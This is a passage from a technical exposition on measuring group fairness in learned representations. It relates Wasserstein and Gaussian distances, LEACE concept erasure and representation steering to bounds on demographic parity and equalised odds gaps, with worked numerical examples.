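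The failure also occurs with data less artificial than values that sit exactly on two points. Suppose group 1 instead consists of two equal clusters centred at −0.9 and +0.9, each normal with standard deviation 0.44. The mean is still 0 and the variance still 1, up to rounding. The rule "yes if |z| is below 0.55" now accepts 42% of group 0 and 21% of group 1. A representation could look like this if, for example, one sex's embeddings formed a separate cluster for each of two scanner types and the other sex's did not.

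*Bounding Wasserstein distance with couplings* (2021) gives a partial remedy that takes little compute. For each coordinate, we compute W2 between the groups by sorting. The square root of the sum of the squared distances is also a lower bound on W2, so we can report the larger of the two bounds. In the two-point example, the coordinate-wise bound is 0.64, which is the exact W2 because there is only one coordinate. In the example with correlations of −0.6 and 0.6, the coordinate-wise bound is 0 and the Gaussian distance is 0.89, so we report 0.89.

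Both bounds can still be zero when the groups have different distributions. Suppose group 0 has two independent N(0, 1) coordinates. In group 1, the first coordinate is N(0, 1), and the second equals the first or its negative, each with probability 1/2. Each coordinate has the same distribution in both groups, and the correlation is zero in both. Yet the rule "yes if |z1| and |z2| differ by less than 0.1" accepts everyone in group 1 and 11% of group 0.

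### What equal means guarantee

Matching means and covariances does not make a representation independent of S, but it rules out certain ways of predicting S from Z. *LEACE* (2023) shows that the groups have equal means exactly when no linear predictor of S achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction under any convex loss. A linear predictor outputs b + w·z for a fixed number b and vector w, and convex losses include squared error and the log loss of logistic regression.

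Replacing each person's prediction b + w·z with the average prediction in their group cannot raise a convex loss. That average is the prediction at the group's mean, so if the group means are equal, everyone gets the same prediction, and the original predictor did no better than this constant. If the means differ, adding a small linear term along the difference between them to the best constant lowers the log loss.

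LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) uses this result to edit embeddings. It rescales the vectors so that every direction has equal variance, removes the part that correlates with S, and undoes the rescaling. Among all affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a shift) that equalise the means, it changes the vectors least in mean squared distance. Everyone's vector goes through the same map, so a hospital can edit a new patient's embedding without knowing the patient's sex. The edit removes a direction from the embeddings, so in the running example, where Z has only one coordinate, LEACE would replace every value with the overall mean.

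*LEACE* tests its edit on BERT embeddings of short biographies labelled with gender and profession. After the edit, logistic regression could predict gender only at chance. The accuracy of a profession classifier fell slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%, and its gap in true-positive rates between men and women, taken as a root mean square over professions, fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the edited embeddings raised the gap to 0.158, with accuracy at 78.1%. The edit makes the mean embeddings of men and women equal over all biographies, but the means can still differ within a profession, and a refitted classifier can use those differences.

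*LEACE* also lists parity for linear classifiers as equivalent to equal means, but it defines parity as the output b + w·z having the same average in each group. The result does not cover decisions made by comparing that output with a threshold, which is how decisions are usually made. For example, if z follows N(0, 1) in one group and N(0, 9) in the other, every linear output has the same average in both groups, but the rule "yes if z is above 1" accepts 16% of the first group and 37% of the second.

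### What equal covariances add

Quirke and Belrose extend the result to polynomials. A quadratic predictor is linear in the coordinates and their pairwise products, so the same argument applies with the products added as features. If the groups have equal means and covariances, no quadratic predictor of S beats the best constant under a convex loss. Conversely, if none beats it under log loss, the means and covariances are equal. The Gaussian distance is therefore zero exactly when a logistic regression on the coordinates and their products, fitted to the whole population, gives everyone the same score.

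The two-point example shows the limit of this guarantee. A cubic predictor also does no better than a constant there, because the average of z³ is 0 in both groups. But the average of z⁴ is 3 in group 0 and 1 in group 1, so a predictor that includes z⁴ does better.

Thresholds are a problem here too. The rule "yes if |z| is below 0.9" is equivalent to "yes if z² is below 0.81", which thresholds a quadratic function. Its parity gap is 0.63. Even the linear rule "yes if z is above 0.9" accepts 18% of group 0 and 50% of group 1. The guarantee covers only predictors fitted by minimising a convex loss, but an adversarial vendor can choose a threshold rule directly.

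Equal means and covariances do limit the parity gap of linear rules with extreme thresholds. Every linear score then has the same mean and standard deviation in both groups, and by Cantelli's inequality at most 1/(1 + k²) of any distribution lies k or more standard deviations above its mean. The parity gap at such a threshold is therefore at most 0.5 for k = 1, 0.2 for k = 2 and 0.1 for k = 3. This is some reassurance for a programme that selects a small minority on a linear score, but the bound barely limits the gap at a threshold near the mean.

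When the distance is small but not zero, it still limits how much a linear score w·z can differ between groups. If Δm is the gap between the groups' average scores and Δs the gap between their standard deviations, then

(Δm)² + (Δs)² ≤ ‖w‖² d².

*Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (Tierny, Charpentier and Hu, 2025) uses the same two gaps to diagnose linear models. It measures unfairness as the average squared W2 distance from each group's scores to the barycentre, weighted by group size. When the features are Gaussian within each group, this measure splits exactly into a part for means and a part for standard deviations. For two groups with population shares p0 and p1, it equals p0p1[(Δm)² + (Δs)²], which is p0p1 times the squared Gaussian distance between the two groups' scores.

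If two groups of equal size have scores distributed as N(0, 1) and N(0, 9), the measure is ¼ × (3 − 1)² = 1, which comes entirely from the difference in standard deviations. Tierny and colleagues say that such a model satisfies weak demographic parity, which requires only equal average predictions, but not the strong demographic parity described earlier.

### Moving one group to match the other

The same quantities also show how to edit a representation. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, change the vectors inside a language model so that those for one kind of text resemble those for another. They consider affine maps that alter only one group and ask which one changes its vectors least. If the aim is only to equalise the means, the answer is to add μ1 − μ0 to every vector in group 0. This leaves the covariances as they were. To equalise the covariances as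 well, the best map is

T(z) = μ1 + A(z − μ0), with A = Σ0^−½ (Σ0^½ Σ1 Σ0^½)^½ Σ0^−½,

which requires covariance matrices of full rank. With one coordinate, A is σ1/σ0. The map centres group 0, stretches it to the spread of group 1 and moves it to group 1's mean. Singh and colleagues point out that it is also the optimal transport map between two Gaussians.

This gives the Gaussian distance a meaning for groups of any shape. T moves group 0 by a root mean square distance of exactly d, and by the Gelbrich bound no other edit that gives group 0 the means and covariances of group 1 moves it less. W2 is the corresponding minimum when the edit must match the whole distribution of group 1.

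Unlike LEACE, T needs to know each person's group, and applying a different map to each group can make the group easier to identify. Suppose Z is a yes/no feature that equals 1 for 50% of group 0 and 20% of group 1. The total variation distance, which is the largest possible parity gap, is 0.3, and d is 0.32. T sends the values 0 and 1 in group 0 to −0.2 and 0.6. Both groups now have mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.4, so d is 0. But the rule "yes if z is 0 or 1" now accepts all of group 1 and none of group 0, so the total variation distance has risen to 1.

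Quirke and Belrose observed a similar effect, which they call backfiring, in image classification. They treated the image's class as the attribute to remove. Their method, QLEACE, applied a separate affine map to each class so that all classes had the same mean and covariance matrix. Pixel values lie within fixed limits, so each map turns the box of possible images into a differently shaped region, which a network can learn to recognise. Simple feedforward networks learned more slowly from the edited images. Two modern architectures, Swin and ConvNeXt, also started slowly, but after about 16 passes through the data their loss dropped sharply and ended lower than on the unedited images. These two therefore predicted the class better from the edited images, even though a quadratic predictor could learn nothing about the class from them. A variant that applies the same map to every image avoids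 this problem but leaves some differences in covariance between classes.

*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) explains that adding the difference in means is the optimal transport map between two Gaussians only if their covariances are equal. Internal vectors from language models often don't follow even a single Gaussian. In the paper's plots of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the vectors for one concept fall into several clusters.

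For example, suppose group 0 has two equal clusters centred at 0 and 10, and group 1 has two centred at 1 and 9, all with standard deviation 1. Both groups have mean 5, so shifting by the difference in means changes nothing. Yet the rule "yes if z is between 0.5 and 9.5" accepts 31% of group 0 and 69% of group 1. The map T brings the clusters of group 0 closer to those of group 1, at 0.96 and 9.04, but it also shrinks their standard deviations to 0.81.

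Abdullaev and colleagues instead match clusters to clusters. They find the optimal transport plan from one group's clusters to the other's, then move each vector by a weighted average of the resulting shifts. The mixture Wasserstein distance, introduced in earlier work, measures the distance between groups under the best such matching of Gaussian clusters. It is never below W2, because it allows fewer couplings. For groups that are mixtures of Gaussians, W2 therefore lies between the Gaussian distance and the mixture distance. In the example, these bounds are 0.98 and 1. For real embeddings, the upper bound depends on how well the clusters describe the data. Abdullaev and colleagues also replace the full cluster covariances with simpler approximations, because large covariance matrices are noisy.

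### Other distances between fitted Gaussians

W2 is only one way to compare the Gaussians fitted to each group. *Learning Disentangled Textual Representations via Statistical Measures of Similarity* (Colombo, Staerman and colleagues, 2022) trains text encoders using W2, the Jeffreys divergence and the Fisher–Rao distance, all with diagonal covariance matrices.

The Jeffreys divergence builds on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average under one distribution of the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities. For one coordinate,

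KL(P0‖P1) = ½ [ln(σ1²/σ0²) + (σ0² + (μ0 − μ1)²)/σ1² − 1].

With a diagonal covariance matrix we add these values over the coordinates. KL changes when the groups swap places, so Colombo and colleagues define the Jeffreys divergence as the average of the two directions. (Other authors use the sum. The KL formula that Colombo and colleagues print also lacks the factor ½, which doubles the result.)

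The Fisher–Rao distance is the length of the shortest path from one Gaussian to the other, where the length of each small step measures how easily data would distinguish the Gaussians at its two ends. Nielsen (2023), in *Fisher-Rao distance and pullback SPD cone distances between multivariate normal distributions*, notes that it has no known closed form except in a few cases. One of these is when both covariances are diagonal. With D = (μ0 − μ1)²/2, a = √(D + (σ0 + σ1)²) and b = √(D + (σ0 − σ1)²), the distance for one coordinate is √2 ln((a + b)/(a − b)). For several coordinates, the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared one-coordinate distances.

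| Group 0 and group 1 | Gaussian distance | Jeffreys | Fisher–Rao | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means 0 and 0.5, both SDs 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.197 |
| Means 0 and 0.5, both SDs 0.1 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 3.78 | 0.988 |
| Means 0 and 0.5, both SDs 5 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.040 |
| Both means 0, SDs 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.323 |
| N(0, 1) and the two points ±1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first three rows, the Jeffreys and Fisher–Rao values rise and fall with total variation, unlike the Gaussian distance. Both divide by the spread within the groups, so rescaling a coordinate does not change them and they avoid the units problem that affects W2. But this division also makes them very large when a coordinate hardly varies, so a coordinate containing only numerical noise can dominate the total. The last row shows that all three measures share the same weakness because each depends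 only on the fitted means and variances.

In this literature, "Gaussian" can also refer to a kernel. Colombo and colleagues train other encoders with Gaussian-kernel MMD, which uses a bell-shaped function to score how close two people's vectors are. This measure compares the groups' whole distributions without assuming they are Gaussian, so it is above zero in the two-point example.

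## What a distance says about demographic parity

If a hospital finds that W1 between men's and women's embeddings is 0.5, it still can't tell how differently a model built on those embeddings will treat men and women. W1 measures how far vectors must move to match the two groups, while demographic parity compares rates of positive decisions. To relate the two, we also need to know how quickly the downstream model's output changes as its input changes.

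### From a distance to a difference in average scores

Many downstream models compute a score g(z), such as an estimated probability of pneumothorax, before anyone answers yes or no. The main argument about such scores has three premises:

1. The model receives only Z.
2. Its score changes by at most L per unit of Z, so |g(z) − g(z′)| ≤ L‖z − z′‖ for every two vectors.
3. Some transport plan moves group 0 onto group 1 with an average move of W1.

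The groups' average scores therefore differ by at most L × W1. The argument is the same as for the dual form of W1, except that the slope is at most L instead of 1. It would fail if the model also received the patient's sex, because the model could then give different scores to a man and a woman with the same vector.

For logistic regression, the score is g(z) = 1/(1 + e^−(a + w·z)). Let b be the length of the weight vector w. The logistic curve is steepest where the score is 0.5, with a slope of 1/4, and w·z changes by at most b per unit of z, so L = b/4. In the running example, the groups follow N(0, 1) and N(0.5, 1) and W1 is 0.5, so with b = 1 the groups' average scores can differ by at most 0.125. If a = −0.25, which puts the score of 0.5 halfway between the group means, the actual difference is 0.103.

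The bound weakens as the weights grow. At b = 8 it reaches 1, which is uninformative because two averages of scores between 0 and 1 can never differ by more than 1. Total variation already limits the difference to 0.197 for any such score, so W1 adds information here only when b is below about 1.6.

Since W1 never exceeds W2, the bound also holds with W2 in place of W1. The bound can fail with the Gaussian distance, which may be smaller than W1. For example, suppose one group follows N(0, 1) and the other takes the values −1 and +1 with equal probability. Both groups have mean 0 and variance 1, so the Gaussian distance is 0. But the score |z|, which is 1-Lipschitz, averages 0.80 in the first group and 1 in the second.

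### Similar people, similar treatment

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proved the result in *Fairness Through Awareness* (later papers cite the 2012 conference version) for classifiers that give each person a probability of a yes and then draw the answer at random. For these classifiers, the difference in average scores between the groups is exactly the parity gap. The paper requires the classifier to treat similar people similarly, so two people's probabilities may differ by no more than the distance between them. The largest parity gap of any such classifier is at most the W1 distance between the groups, also called the Earthmover distance, and equals it if no two people are more than 1 apart.

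The equality leads to an exact version of the bound. Scores between 0 and 1 never differ by more than 1, so we can charge each move L times its length or 1, whichever is less. The cheapest plan under this capped charge costs exactly the largest difference in average scores that any score between 0 and 1 with slope at most L can produce. For the running example this gives:

| Steepest slope L | L × W1 | Largest possible difference in average scores |
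|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.050 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.169 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.190 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.197 |

The capped cost is close to L × W1 for flat scores and approaches the total variation distance for steep ones. Charpentier, Hu and Ratz (2023), in *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters*, point out that total variation is also a transport cost, in which any move costs 1, however short.

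Two features of the setting in *Fairness Through Awareness* do not carry over to embeddings. In that paper, the distance reflects how similar two people are for a particular task, and a regulator or civil rights organisation might set and publish it. The distance between two embeddings is a by-product of training the encoder, and two patients with nearly equal vectors may have little in common for the task at hand. In the paper, the trusted owner of the data also does the classification and can enforce the limit on slope. A hospital that hands out vectors cannot control what recipients do with them.

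### Thresholds are not smooth

The premise about slope is the weak point, as the earlier example with each group at a single point shows. Suppose group 0 is at 0 and group 1 is at 0.01, so that W1 = 0.01. A logistic score with b = 1 that equals 0.5 at the midpoint gives group 0 a score of 0.49875 and group 1 a score of 0.50125, a difference of 0.0025, which the bound allows. But if the hospital accepts only scores above 0.5, it accepts all of group 1 and none of group 0, so the parity gap is 1.

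The score in this example is smooth, but the decision jumps at the threshold, so no finite L satisfies the premise for the decision. A steep score has a similar effect without a threshold. With b = 1,000 and the same midpoint, the average scores are 0.007 and 0.993.

Recipients could limit the slope, for example by penalising large weights, but those who want accuracy may have reason not to. If the difference between 0 and 0.01 helps to predict the disease, training will tend to increase the weight until the model can use that difference.

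### A bound that holds at every threshold

The gap of 1 arose because each group sat on a single point. If one group's scores are spread out, few people lie close to any threshold, and small moves carry few people across it. Ross (2011), in *Fundamentals of Stein's method*, gives a bound that makes this precise. If W1 is the distance between two groups' scores and one group's density never exceeds C, the parity gap at any threshold is at most

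√(2 × C × W1).

The other group can have any distribution. To prove the bound, suppose that group 1 has the limited density, and let h be a ramp that equals 1 for scores up to t, falls in a straight line to 0 at t + ε, and stays there. Its slope is 1/ε, so its averages in the two groups differ by at most W1/ε. The ramp counts everyone at or below t in full, and it counts people between t and t + ε in part. In group 1 these partial counts add at most Cε/2. Therefore

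P(score ≤ t | S = 0) ≤ E[h | S = 0] ≤ E[h | S = 1] + W1/ε ≤ P(score ≤ t | S = 1) + Cε/2 + W1/ε.

A wider ramp shrinks W1/ε but increases Cε/2. Their sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, at ε = √(2W1/C), where it equals √(2 × C × W1). A ramp that ends at t instead of starting there gives the same bound on the opposite difference.

In the running example, the density of N(0, 1) peaks at 0.399, so the bound on the largest gap is √(2 × 0.399 × 0.5) = 0.63. The true largest gap is 0.197.

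The bound becomes relatively looser as the groups move closer together, because it shrinks with the square root of W1 while the gap between two shifted normal distributions shrinks in proportion to W1. For a shift of 0.01, the bound is 0.089 and the true gap is 0.004. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.05 with this bound, an auditor would need W1 to be about 0.003 or less, even though the true gap is already below 0.05 at a shift of 0.125. Gaunt and Li (2022), in *Bounding Kolmogorov distances through Wasserstein and related integral probability metrics*, also note that the bound is typically loose. For example, it gives a rate of n^−¼ in the central limit theorem, where the true rate is n^−½.

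Still, some distributions reach the bound exactly. Suppose both groups' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but the software rounds group 0's scores between 0.5 and 0.6 down to 0.5. This moves 10% of group 0's scores by an average of 0.05, so W1 = 0.005. With C = 1, the bound is √0.01 = 0.1. The rule "yes if the score is above 0.5" accepts 50% of group 1 and 40% of group 0, a gap of exactly 0.1. So no formula that uses only C and W1 can give a smaller bound in general.

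The bound also does not depend on the scale of the scores, whereas W1 alone does. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies W1 by 10 but divides the peak density C by 10, so C × W1 stays the same. Using the bound requires knowing or estimating C.

The bound covers only threshold rules. For example, if the range from 0 to 1 is divided into 100 strips of width 0.01, with group 0 spread evenly over the odd-numbered strips and group 1 over the even-numbered ones, then C = 2 and W1 = 0.01, so no threshold can produce a gap above 0.2. The largest gap a threshold actually produces is 0.02, but the rule "yes if z is in an even-numbered strip" has a gap of 1. Gaunt and Li extend the bound to vectors, but only for rules where the answer is yes when every coordinate is at or below its own threshold. The constant in their general result is not explicit and may depend on the dimension, although they give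 an explicit one for normal distributions.

A finite population has no density, so the bound does not apply to it directly. Ye, Hanasusanto and Xie (2024), in *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance*, prove limits on the largest parity gap in this case. They start from the fact that W1 is the area under the parity gap plotted against the threshold. Let R be the distance between the lowest and highest scores across both groups, and let ℓ be the total length of the thresholds at which the gap is largest. The largest gap then lies between W1/R and W1/ℓ. For the three men with values 0, 1 and 3 and the three women with values 1, 2 and 6, W1 = 1.67, R = 6 and ℓ = 5, so the limits are 0.28 and 0.33. The largest gap is 1/3.

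The upper limit has little practical use, because anyone who knows ℓ has already computed the gaps. The lower limit is more informative: for scores between 0 and 1, R is at most 1, so some threshold has a parity gap of at least W1.

### Predictions of a number

Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, combines the slope argument with the density bound for models that predict a number, such as a student's grade. If W1 between the groups' representations is at most ε and the prediction changes by at most ρ per unit of Z, then W1 between the groups' predictions is at most ρε. Zhao concludes that the gap at any threshold is at most 2√(Cρε), where C is the largest density of the predictions. Applying Ross's bound directly gives √(2Cρε), which is smaller by a factor of √2.

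Flattening a predictor lowers ρ but can also raise C, so it does not necessarily reduce the value of the formula. Suppose Z is a single number and the prediction is linear in it. Halving the slope squeezes the predictions together and doubles their density, so Cρ stays the same. It should, because we can choose a threshold on the flatter predictions that reproduces the old decisions.

Zhao also shows that if predictions satisfy demographic parity, meaning they have the same distribution in both groups, the two groups' average absolute errors add up to at least the W1 distance between their true outcomes. This is because each group's average error is at least the W1 distance between its predictions and its outcomes, and a single distribution of predictions cannot be close to two distributions of outcomes that are far apart. If one group's true grades average 0.2 more than the other's, the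 two errors add up to at least 0.2, even when the features determine the grades exactly.

Zhao tested a training penalty based on W1 on the Law School dataset, using a network with three hidden layers. Without the penalty, the largest gap at any threshold averaged 0.296 over five runs. With penalty weights of 0.1, 1, 5 and 10, it fell to 0.222, 0.116, 0.084 and 0.048. Overall error stayed between 0.030 and 0.035 throughout. At the heaviest penalty, the reported variation between runs was 0.059, which is larger than the average gap. The method also clips the predictor's weights, which limits its slope, and Zhao does not report W1 before and after training. So the experiment supports the method as a whole but does not show how much of the improvement came from a smaller W1.

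### A large distance that the model ignores

The bounds are upper limits on the parity gap, so a large distance doesn't imply a large gap. Suppose Z has two coordinates, and the groups' means differ by 100 in the first while the second has the same distribution in both groups. W1 is then at least 100, and a probe could identify almost everyone's group if the spread within each group is moderate. A pneumothorax model that uses only the second coordinate still has a parity gap of 0 at every threshold.

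For a linear score w·z, only the difference between the groups along w matters. If the groups differ by a shift of length 0.5 and w points in a random direction in 1,000 dimensions, the shift's component along w is typically about 0.016. But training does not choose w at random, and if the disease is more common in one sex, a model fitted to predict it may well give weight to coordinates that encode sex.

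Once a particular model exists, an auditor can avoid this uncertainty by measuring the distance between the groups' scores instead of their representations, but the result applies only to that model.

### One threshold or the whole distribution of scores

When the output is only yes (1) or no (0), W1 equals the demographic parity gap. If 40% of one group and 60% of the other get a yes, the optimal transport plan changes the output for 20% of one group by 1, so W1 = 0.2. Ye and colleagues prove that their Wasserstein measure recovers demographic parity in this case for every order of the distance. The scale still depends on the order, since W2 is the square root of the gap, here about 0.45.

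The parity gap between two groups' scores depends on the threshold used to accept people. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, criticise the two figures researchers usually report, the gap at one threshold and the difference in average scores. In one of their examples, group 0 has four people with a score of 0.4 and one with 0.9, and everyone in group 1 has 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, but a threshold of 0.45 accepts 20% of group 0 and all of group 1. The W1 distance between the two groups' scores is 0.16, so it reflects the difference.

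In another example, group 0 has scores of 0.35 and 0.55 and group 1 has 0.45 and 0.65. A threshold of 0.5 accepts half of each group, but a threshold of 0.6 accepts none of group 0 and half of group 1, a gap of 0.5 (the paper prints 0.67). Thresholds change in practice, and Han and colleagues give the example of colleges, whose numbers of applicants and places vary from year to year.

"Retiring ΔDP" proposes two replacements for the demographic parity gap (ΔDP). One is W1 between the groups' scores, which is the gap in positive rates averaged over all thresholds, and the other is twice the total variation distance. Its criteria for a good measure are that it is zero exactly when the groups' scores have the same distribution and that it does not change under an invertible transformation of the scores. W1 fails the second criterion because it depends on the scale of the scores.

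Han and colleagues re-evaluated existing methods and found that the choice of measure affects how successful a method looks. On US census data about employment, a fairness penalty during training reduced the difference in average scores between men and women by 94%, from 6.73 to 0.39 percentage points. The average gap over all thresholds fell by only 54%, from 7.12 to 3.30 points, because the score distributions still differed after the averages had become similar.

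Insurers can use a score directly to set a price, without a threshold. In the French motor insurance data used by Charpentier and colleagues, the average predicted chance of a claim is 8.94% for men, 8.20% for women and 8.67% overall. Raising each woman's predicted risk by almost 6% and lowering each man's by 3% equalises the averages. But applying the same percentage change to everyone in a group doesn't account for other differences between the distributions, so men and women can still face different chances of a very high premium.

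Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022), in *Metrizing Fairness*, give a more general reason to use distances. They define parity by the largest gap between the groups over all thresholds, which statisticians call the Kolmogorov distance, and compare it with other distances, including W1. Each distance is the largest difference between the groups' averages for any function in a chosen family. Rychener and colleagues interpret these functions as people's preferences. Suppose a prediction sets your salary, and you must judge the system before you know your group, your other traits or your preferences. A small distance means that your expected satisfaction would be nearly the same in either group, for every preference in the family.

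Under the Kolmogorov distance, people care only whether their salary passes some level, whereas under W1 their satisfaction changes by at most one unit per dollar. The two distances can rank unequal outcomes in opposite orders. Suppose everyone in group 0 earns $50,000. If everyone in group 1 earns $50,100, the Kolmogorov distance is 1 and W1 is $100. If instead 90% of group 1 earn $50,000 and 10% earn $30,000, the Kolmogorov distance falls to 0.1 while W1 rises to $2,000.

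Rychener and colleagues conclude that there is no objective reason to prefer the Kolmogorov distance, and they favour distances that are easier to optimise during training. That seems right for salaries and premiums. But for a loan with a fixed cut-off, only the gap at the cut-off affects applicants, and W1 averages it with the gaps at thresholds that nobody uses.

The distance between the scores can also be zero when most people would call the treatment unfair. Rychener and colleagues describe an employer who sets salaries by predicting skill from college grades. Younger candidates' grades match their skill exactly, while older candidates' grades are unrelated to their skill, which depends on experience the employer cannot see. The most accurate predictor that satisfies parity applies the same grade-based formula to everyone. The two age groups then have identical distributions of predicted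 skill, but older candidates' salaries are unrelated to their actual skill.

Dwork and colleagues give an example of deliberate unfairness. An employer could satisfy demographic parity by inviting enough members of a minority to interview, but choose unqualified ones and then cite their failure as a reason not to hire from the group.

Parity can also help when the labels are biased. In another example from *Metrizing Fairness*, the recorded label understates how often one group truly succeeds at a given feature value. The most accurate predictor of the recorded label gets the true label wrong 40% of the time, compared with 30% for the best predictor under parity.

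### A simulation that compares W2 with disparate impact

del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2018), in *A Central Limit Theorem for L_p transportation cost*, examined how the distance relates to disparate impact, the ratio between the groups' rates of positive decisions. They used the Adult Income data, with 29,825 people, and fitted a logistic regression that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Its inputs were age, education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. They then moved the men's and women's features step by step towards a common distribution, using the repair method that Feldman and colleagues proposed in 2015. At each step they measured the squared W2 distance between the sexes' scores, the disparate impact and how well the scores revealed a person's sex.

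As the distance fell, the ratio rose. It reached 0.8, the threshold in the 80 percent rule, when the squared distance dropped below 0.00225 (a W2 of about 0.047). Sex also became harder to predict from the scores.

The two measures improved together along one repair path, for one dataset and one classifier, which does not establish that 0.047 is a safe distance elsewhere. If all of one group scored just below the cut-off and all of the other just above it, the ratio would be 0 however small W2 was. The unit of the distance is also unclear, because the paper describes the score as an estimated probability but prints a formula for its logarithm.

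The choice of a safe distance matters because del Barrio and colleagues also propose a statistical test that depends on it. An auditor using the test starts by assuming that the distance is at least Δ0, and concludes that the groups are similar only if the data give good evidence against this. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the model is fair, but the auditor has to choose Δ0. To choose it from a simulation like theirs, the auditor would need to rerun the simulation with the scores and cut-off that the model will actually use.

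## Equalised odds and distances computed within each label

The distances so far compare all men with all women. Equalised odds compares men who have a disease with women who have it, and healthy men with healthy women, so measuring how far a representation could violate it requires a separate distance for each value of the true label Y.

### One distance for each label

The argument repeats the one for demographic parity inside each label. Suppose that, among people with the same label, Z has the same distribution in both groups:

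P(Z ∈ A | S = 0, Y = y) = P(Z ∈ A | S = 1, Y = y) for every set A and for y = 0 and y = 1.

Let A be the set of vectors that a downstream model classifies as positive. The equation for y = 1 makes the true-positive rates equal, and the equation for y = 0 makes the false-positive rates equal. Zhao, Coston and colleagues state this result for every classifier that receives only Z in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019).

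The condition is also necessary. If men and women with the disease have different distributions of Z, some set A is more probable in one group than in the other, and the rule "yes if z is in A" has unequal true-positive rates. The largest gap in true-positive rates that any yes/no rule can produce is the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of Z among people with Y = 1. For false-positive rates, it is the same distance among people with Y = 0. The slope bound also applies within each label, so among people with the disease, the average scores of men and women differ by at most L times the W1 distance between their distributions of Z.

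Unlike an overall distance, a within-label distance covers only one task, and the hospital needs that task's labels to compute it. No useful representation can guarantee equalised odds for every conceivable task. For any yes/no feature of Z that takes both values in each group, we can define a label Y that equals the feature in group 0 and its opposite in group 1. A model that outputs the feature then has a true-positive rate of 1 in group 0 and 0 in group 1. Such a label is contrived, but a guarantee for every task would have to cover it.

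### Combining the two distances

An auditor who wants a single number can take the larger of the two distances or an average. The larger one matches the definition of equalised odds, which fails if either rate differs. An average can hide a large distance within a rare label. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and W1 between the sexes is 0.5 among those who have it and 0.05 among those who don't. The larger distance is 0.5 and the plain average is 0.275, but an average weighted by the number of patients is only 0.095.

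Zhao and colleagues give the two labels equal weight. They train an encoder against two adversaries, one for each label, and add the adversaries' scores. Each adversary tries to predict S from Z among people with its label. They score it by its balanced error, so a small group counts as much as a large one.

With total variation, the average of the two distances is an upper bound on a classifier's equalised odds violation, measured as the average of the gaps in the two error rates. No classifier may reach this bound, because a single rule has to produce both gaps, and the rule with the largest gap among diseased people may have only a small one among healthy people. Some rule always produces a gap equal to the larger distance. For an audit, the larger distance is probably the better headline figure, with both distances reported beside it. Splitting the data by label also leaves fewer people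 in each comparison, which makes the estimates noisier.

### Independent overall, different within each label

Let Y and S be independent fair coin flips, and let Z = Y xor S, which is 1 when Y and S differ and 0 when they match. Each row of the table has probability 1/4.

| S | Y | Z | Is the prediction Ŷ = Z correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
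| 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

Z equals 1 for half of each group, so it is independent of S. W1, W2, the Gaussian distance and total variation are all 0, and every downstream model satisfies demographic parity. But a model that outputs Z has a true-positive rate of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0 in group 0, and the reverse in group 1. Within each label, everyone in one group has Z = 0 and everyone in the other has Z = 1, so both within-label W1 distances are 1.

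Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, call it a common misunderstanding that a representation without sensitive information makes predictions fair by every definition. They show that the guarantee does hold if Z also predicts Y perfectly. Y is then a function of Z, so the pair (Z, Y) is independent of S. This makes Z independent of S within each label, which gives equalised odds. If Z is only nearly independent of S and predicts Y only nearly perfectly, the violation of equalised odds is at most a constant times the larger of the two shortfalls. The constant depends on the base rates and group sizes.

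High overall accuracy does not necessarily protect a small group. Shen and colleagues are not much concerned about tasks that Z predicts badly, since an inaccurate model is unlikely to be deployed. The table supports them, because the model there is right only half the time. But if group 1 were 5% of the population and everything else stayed the same, Z would still be independent of S, and the model that outputs Z would be right for 95% of people and wrong for everyone in group 1. Shen and colleagues' constant has to be large to allow for this case.

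### Equal within each label, different overall

Now suppose Z has the same distribution in both groups within each label. Let M1 be its distribution among people with Y = 1 and M0 its distribution among people with Y = 0. If r0 and r1 are the groups' base rates, then

P0 = r0 M1 + (1 − r0) M0 and P1 = r1 M1 + (1 − r1) M0.

For any function f, the difference between the group means is therefore (r1 − r0) times the difference between the means of f under M1 and M0. Taking the maximum over functions with slope at most 1 gives, by the dual form of W1,

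W1(P0, P1) = |r0 − r1| × W1(M0, M1).

If the base rates are 0.3 and 0.1, and in both groups z follows N(0, 1) for healthy people and N(5, 1) for diseased people, the overall distance is 0.2 × 5 = 1.0. That is twice the distance in the running example, yet every downstream model satisfies equalised odds. For example, the rule "yes if z > 2.5" flags 99.4% of diseased people and 0.6% of healthy people in each group.

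The overall distance grows as Z better separates diseased people from healthy ones, so reducing it would remove information about the disease.

The same calculation with total variation gives |r0 − r1| × TV(M0, M1), which is 0.198 here. Since total variation never exceeds 1, no downstream model's parity gap can exceed the difference in base rates. Zhao and colleagues prove this and point out that the perfect classifier has exactly that gap. W2, however, is not proportional to the difference in base rates. If Z is 0 for every healthy person and 5 for every diseased one, a fifth of the probability has to move a distance of 5, so W1 is again 1.0 but W2 is √(0.2 × 25) = 2.24.

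In most data, the groups differ both in their base rates and within the labels. Let D1 and D0 be the W1 distances between the groups among people with Y = 1 and Y = 0, and let B be the W1 distance between diseased and healthy people in group 1. Then

W1(P0, P1) ≤ r0 D1 + (1 − r0) D0 + |r0 − r1| B.

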